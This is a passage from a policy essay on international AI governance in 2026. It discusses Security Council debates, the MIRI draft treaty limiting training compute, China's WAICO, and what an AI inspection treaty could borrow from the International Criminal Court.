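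France went furthest of the permanent members. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight and create a global mechanism for governing AI, Xinhua's Chinese-language service reported. Miliband called for rigorous testing, government access to information about AI companies' activities and a single set of global principles and standards. Russia's deputy representative said each state should decide on its own controls and that international dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus.

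China's representative, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony", as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reported. Kratsios repeated the American position, telling the Council that a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

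In October the Council unanimously adopted a resolution, drafted by Greece, on the use of digital technologies to abuse children in armed conflict (UA.News' *UN Security Council adopts resolution on digital threats to children*). This suggests its members can agree on technology when the subject is harm in existing wars.

Latvia made AI a priority of its November presidency of the Council but said the Council did not intend to create global AI rules, which it considered a task for the General Assembly. Latvia and Greece also created an informal expert group on emerging threats, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*.

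In the Council's debate on 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The Egyptian news site Elbalad reported that Fu wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing technology but warned against stretching the concept of national security too far. By the end of the month, the Council had not found AI to be a threat to the peace or required states to control its development.

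### The American and Chinese vetoes

The United States and China lead in AI development, so an inspectorate would need access to both, and either could veto its creation. The United States has rejected global governance of AI outright. China is more favourable to a UN role, but it argued in 1993 that an international tribunal needed a treaty, and Fu's warning about national security suggests it would resist compulsory inspections. Abstaining would be unattractive to both, because the resolution would still bind them. They might accept a body that inspected only other countries, but it would miss many of the most advanced systems. Even if both agreed to a full inspectorate, each could later veto stricter limits or new powers. The two countries would have to reach an agreement first, and the Council could then extend some of that agreement's terms to the rest of the world, as it did with the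 duties in Resolution 1540.

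## What an AI oversight treaty can learn from the International Criminal Court

The American and Chinese vetoes make a Council-created AI body unlikely for now, and Ukraine's tribunal shows that governments can use a treaty to get around a veto. Two treaty texts on AI already exist, one written by researchers and one that governments have signed.

### Two treaty texts and a dialogue

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research group that warns that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. In November 2025 its staff published a complete draft treaty to prevent this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China. Both would be the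 first members of its Executive Council, so each would in practice have a veto.

The draft bans any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. For states that stayed outside, the proposal includes chip export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting their projects.

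Scher and colleagues acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will for such a treaty. A year later, the United States still lacked it. In November 2026 Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

China's proposal has gone further, but it concerns a different kind of body. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). None of the 29 belonged to the G7 or the European Union (The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*). By November there were 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. China's legislature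 ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), before any other signatory did. The Russian broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November that Russia's government had accepted it.

It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. The Russian site Klerk.ru reported that it took effect on 26 November, but gave the same date for the Russian government's decree and may have confused the two. Members have nevertheless begun to meet. At a gathering in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

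WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The Chinese foreign ministry has stressed practical help for developing countries, and neither it nor Xinhua has described any power to inspect data centres or limit training. Eight days after the signing, Jianyun Huang, a Chinese legal scholar, argued in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that WAICO should set binding safety standards and monitor compliance. Under his proposal, states would first agree on a framework convention and then add duties in separate protocols as they reached consensus.

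The United States and China, whose participation matters most, have so far preferred bilateral talks. In September 2026 their officials held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Both governments scheduled the next round for November. The Greek technology site InfoCom reported that the White House did not say when the channel would start or which incidents it would cover. In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

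Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that was possible given relations between the two countries.

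Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

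Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, once proposed an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He now thinks states do not want one. The evidence from 2026 supports his view when it comes to an agency that could restrict states' own companies. WAICO has 38 founding members, but they joined an organisation that promises to share technology. The drafting choices below would matter only if states changed their minds, for example after a serious accident, when governments might have to negotiate quickly.

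### Who must join before the treaty takes effect

The Rome Statute required ratification by any 60 states, which let the ICC start within four years without the United States, China or Russia. The 2023 high seas treaty on protecting marine life also required 60 ratifications and was in force by January 2026, again without the United States, according to The Brussels Times' *WWF urges Belgium 'to put its money where its mouth is'*.

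The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the opposite rule. It cannot take effect until all 44 states listed in its annex ratify it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. The United States and China signed but never ratified it, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions, but it cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect. An AI body would depend far more on such inspections, because training a model produces no seismic waves that distant stations could detect.

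Another option is for a treaty to take effect once its members account for enough of the regulated activity. The Cape Town Agreement of 2012, on the safety of fishing vessels, needed at least 22 states with 3,600 large vessels between them. It will take effect in February 2027, after 28 states with 3,754 vessels joined, according to Marine Technology News' *Argentina Accedes Cape Town Agreement, Entry into Force February 2027* (2026). China, which has one of the world's largest fishing fleets, is not among them. An AI treaty could require its members to hold a certain share of the world's AI chips between them. However, if one country held 60% of the chips, any requirement above 40% would give that country a veto without naming it.

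The ICC's rule suits a court because a court can hold useful trials even if only some states join. But if only cautious states accept a limit on AI training, companies elsewhere can keep training and take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that an AI treaty could treat only two states as indispensable, whereas the test-ban treaty's drafters gave 44 governments the power to block it.

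The treaty could also set a different rule for when each duty takes effect. Incident reporting and shared testing are useful among any group of states, so they could begin after a modest number of ratifications. The limit on AI training could take effect later, once the United States and China had both joined. Huang's framework convention with separate protocols would allow this. The danger is that governments would accept reporting and testing but never the limit on training, though they would at least have trained inspectors and tested their methods.

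### A foreign company's data centre

The ICC can try a non-member's citizen for a crime committed on a member's territory. An AI treaty could likewise cover every data centre on members' territory, whoever owned it. The legal argument for this is stronger than the ICC's because a state can already license and inspect a business on its own territory, and a foreign company does not have the immunity of a serving president. Immunity could still become an issue if the company was working for its own government's armed forces.

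A company can choose where to train its models, so jurisdiction by territory alone would encourage companies to move to non-members, and poorer members might lose investment to countries that stayed out. A company can also control a training run from abroad, so inspectors might find the chips in one country and the people who understood the run in another.

For this reason, a treaty should also cover members' own companies wherever they train AI models, as the ICC covers members' citizens wherever they commit crimes. It could go further and require members to attach conditions to the chips they export. The United States already does something similar for its own purposes. On 16 November 2026, its Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. Those restrictions depend on who the customer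 is and where the chips come from, as well as where the data centre is.

The United States obtained promises from other governments not to surrender Americans to the ICC. A country outside an AI treaty could likewise use its supply of chips to make members promise to keep inspectors out of its companies' data centres. The treaty should therefore forbid members to make such agreements. This might deter some governments from joining, but a member that had exempted the largest data centres in its territory would contribute little to oversight.

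### How much warning a departing state must give

ICC members must give one year's notice of withdrawal, and the court can continue with matters already under its consideration. Arms control treaties usually allow faster exits. A party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have threatened its supreme interests. The leading AI states would probably insist on a similar clause in an AI oversight treaty.

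Even three months is much longer than some training runs take. If each H100 chip performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1,000 of them could complete a run at the draft's upper limit in about 12 days. The largest commercial models take far longer, but a state could prepare in secret and start the run on the day its duties ended. During the notice period, inspectors would still keep their access, and other members would have warning and could stop chip exports to the departing state or consider leaving themselves.

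An AI treaty could also copy the ICC's rule that duties a state took on as a member survive its withdrawal, so that a state could not escape an inquiry by leaving once inspectors became suspicious. The rule worked against Duterte, but the court got custody of him only six years after the Philippines had left. A former member that kept inspectors out for that long could train many models. The rule is worth including because it has little downside, but governments should not rely on it.

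An AI treaty should state exactly which event preserves the oversight body's powers after a state withdraws. In Duterte's case, judges had to decide whether a preliminary examination was enough. The treaty could avoid such a dispute by specifying that the body may still inspect any training run that began before the withdrawal took effect, along with the resulting model.

### Who pays for the inspectors

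The ICC bases contributions on national income, so it depends on Japan and a few European states for funding. An AI inspectorate could instead charge states according to how much computing capacity they host. The United States and China would then pay most of the budget if they joined. Without them, the members would pay largely to inspect foreign companies.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that declares chemical weapons must pay for verifying their destruction. Members of an AI treaty could similarly charge companies a fixed fee for each chip in a monitored facility and pass the money on to the inspectorate. This funding would grow with the number of chips, so the inspectorate would depend less on annual negotiations with governments that want zero nominal growth in its budget. The treaty should set the fee, because companies could otherwise threaten to withhold money from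 inspectors they disliked.

Interruptions would do more damage to an inspectorate than to a court, which can sometimes postpone a trial if it runs short of money. An inspectorate that loses access for a month may never find out what the chips did in that time. The IAEA had this problem in Iran, where the government removed the agency's monitoring cameras in 2022. The IAEA later reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran had made. An AI body should therefore hold at least a year's costs in reserve before it starts, much as the founders of the Ukraine tribunal require cash for its first year.

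### What a referral clause would add

A referral clause like the Rome Statute's would let the Security Council send an AI treaty's inspectors to a country that hasn't joined the treaty, without creating a new body. As with the ICC, that country's duty to cooperate would come from the UN Charter. The Council would find it easier to justify inspecting one country's dangerous project than setting up a permanent inspectorate for the whole world.

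The clause would not help against the United States or China, since either could veto a referral of itself. It would probably not help against a close ally of either. It might help if a company moved its work to a small country that none of the permanent members wanted to protect.

An AI treaty could let the body's governing board refuse unfunded referrals like those of Darfur and Libya. But the American position on Darfur suggests that a strict funding requirement could mean no referral at all, so the board should be allowed, but not required, to refuse. It could also refuse if the resolution ordered only the target state to cooperate, since the chips, cloud services and staff might be in several other countries.

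The treaty might also need a clause that lets the AI body report a member to the Security Council, for example for expelling its inspectors. Under its statute, the IAEA reports serious non-compliance by its members to the Council. Its board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The ICC has used a similar power to report states that failed to make arrests, with little result. Here too, a permanent member could use its veto to protect itself or an ally.

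If governments want the Council to be able to pause inspections, Article 16 of the Rome Statute is a sensible model, because no permanent member can stop a case alone. But its twelve-month pause would be far too long for an AI inspection, and even a few weeks could let a company finish the work under inspection.

### Banks, cloud services and chips

The American sanctions on the ICC suggest that an AI oversight body would be vulnerable to the same kind of pressure, although no such body exists yet. The ICC found that it depended on American banks and software. An AI oversight body would depend on those too, and it would also need powerful chips to test models and probably cloud services to store and process what its inspectors collected.

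Scher and colleagues also want to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips that would show whether someone was using the chips to train a new model. Inspectors could then visit less often, but the chipmaker would have to build the mechanism and keep it secure. If the chipmaker's government was outside the treaty, it could forbid the company to help. Recent American restrictions on remote access show that a government can also regulate the use of chips already in another country.

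A treaty's privileges and immunities do not bind a state that has not joined. Members would have to reduce the body's exposure to such states in advance, for example by buying testing equipment before the body opened, using software that no single company controls and giving the body an account at a member's central bank. The ICC is now making some of these changes under a deadline, which makes work such as replacing an accounting system harder. Dependence on advanced chips is the hardest to remove, because very few companies can design or make them and older chips soon become too slow for testing the latest models.

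The same dependence could strengthen the treaty if the states that supply chips joined it. They could refuse to sell chips to any company that rejected inspections, which is leverage the ICC has never had over a suspect.

### One training run under three treaties

Suppose that Southland has joined an AI treaty and Northland has not. A Northland company rents 1,000 H100 chips in Southland and begins a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the upper limit in the MIRI draft. At the speed assumed above, the run will take about 35 days. Within three hours it passes the lower threshold, above which it needs approval. Inspectors discover it on day ten. By then the company has done more than a quarter of the work and saved a copy of the unfinished model in Northland.

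| Treaty | In Southland | In Northland |
|---|---|---|
| Among willing states | Southland must stop the run | The company can finish it |
| Requires the leading AI states, including Northland | No treaty in force while Northland stays out | No duty unless Northland joins |
| Among willing states, with a referral clause | Southland must stop the run | The Council can order Northland to stop it, if nobody vetoes |

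Under the treaty among willing states, Southland can send in inspectors and cut off the chips without asking Northland. This is the delegation argument for the ICC, and it is harder to dispute here. The company then resumes from its saved copy at home and, with the same number of chips, needs about 25 more days. Southland has kept its promise, but the company still finishes the model, a few days or weeks later than planned. If Northland is powerful, it may also punish Southland or the inspectorate for interfering.

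The second treaty has no effect while Northland, one of the states it names, refuses to ratify. Southland could still stop the run under its own law, but without help from international inspectors. If Northland did join, the result would be much better than under the first treaty, because the company would face the same limit at home. If Northland were not one of the named states, the treaty could be in force without it, and the leading AI states could stop supplying Northland with chips. Of the three designs, this one could do the most to prevent the model from being built, but it is also the most likely never to take effect.

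With a referral clause, Southland again stops the run on its own territory, and the Council then has about 25 days to consider Northland. That could be enough, since in 2011 the Council referred Libya to the ICC less than two weeks after the uprising there began. But most of its members would have to accept quickly that an unfinished model threatened the peace, based on technical evidence that Northland would dispute. If Northland were a permanent member, it would veto the resolution, and the outcome would be the same as under the first treaty.

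In all three cases, Southland fails because of the saved copy. A treaty could reduce the problem by making approval a condition of renting the chips, so that the run never began. The data centre's owner would then have to check its customers, and no criminal court offers a model for such a system.

### Where courts are a poor guide to inspection

A criminal court decides after the event whether a particular person is guilty, and it should acquit if there is reasonable doubt. Inspectors under an AI treaty have to detect a violation while someone can still stop it, so they would often have to act on evidence too weak to convict anyone, such as unexplained electricity use. If they waited for proof beyond reasonable doubt, the company would probably have finished training the model. Mistakenly pausing a training run for a few days is also much less serious than mistakenly imprisoning someone,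 so the safeguards can be lighter, provided the company can appeal quickly.

An AI treaty's limit on computing would also need revising more often than the ICC's list of crimes. Murdering prisoners will still be a crime in fifty years, but a fixed limit would become looser in practice, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations. The ICC's procedure for amending its jurisdiction, which requires ratification by seven-eighths of the members, would be far too slow. Scher and colleagues would keep the number of states that must agree to a change small, which is faster but gives other members little say. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten existing limits by a vote that binds all of them without new ratifications. This looks like a better model for an AI treaty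 than the ICC's procedure or Scher and colleagues' proposal.

Courts are also a misleading guide to how independent an AI oversight body should be. The MIRI draft deliberately supports separate efforts by the United States and China to verify each other's compliance, because neither country would rely entirely on international staff. In a criminal trial, it would be unacceptable for the accuser's government to collect its own evidence and then help decide the verdict. Inspectors would also have to keep many of their findings secret to protect companies' designs, whereas criminal trials should normally be public.

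Technical agencies have more experience with these problems. Huang pointed to the IAEA, which combines on-site inspections with checks on facility design and can examine some states more closely under additional protocols. He also cited the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose members must notify it when they depart from its standards, a modest duty that has helped produce wide compliance. These precedents are imperfect because a company can copy a finished model to another country in hours, whereas a plane that breaks the rules still has to land at another country's airport.
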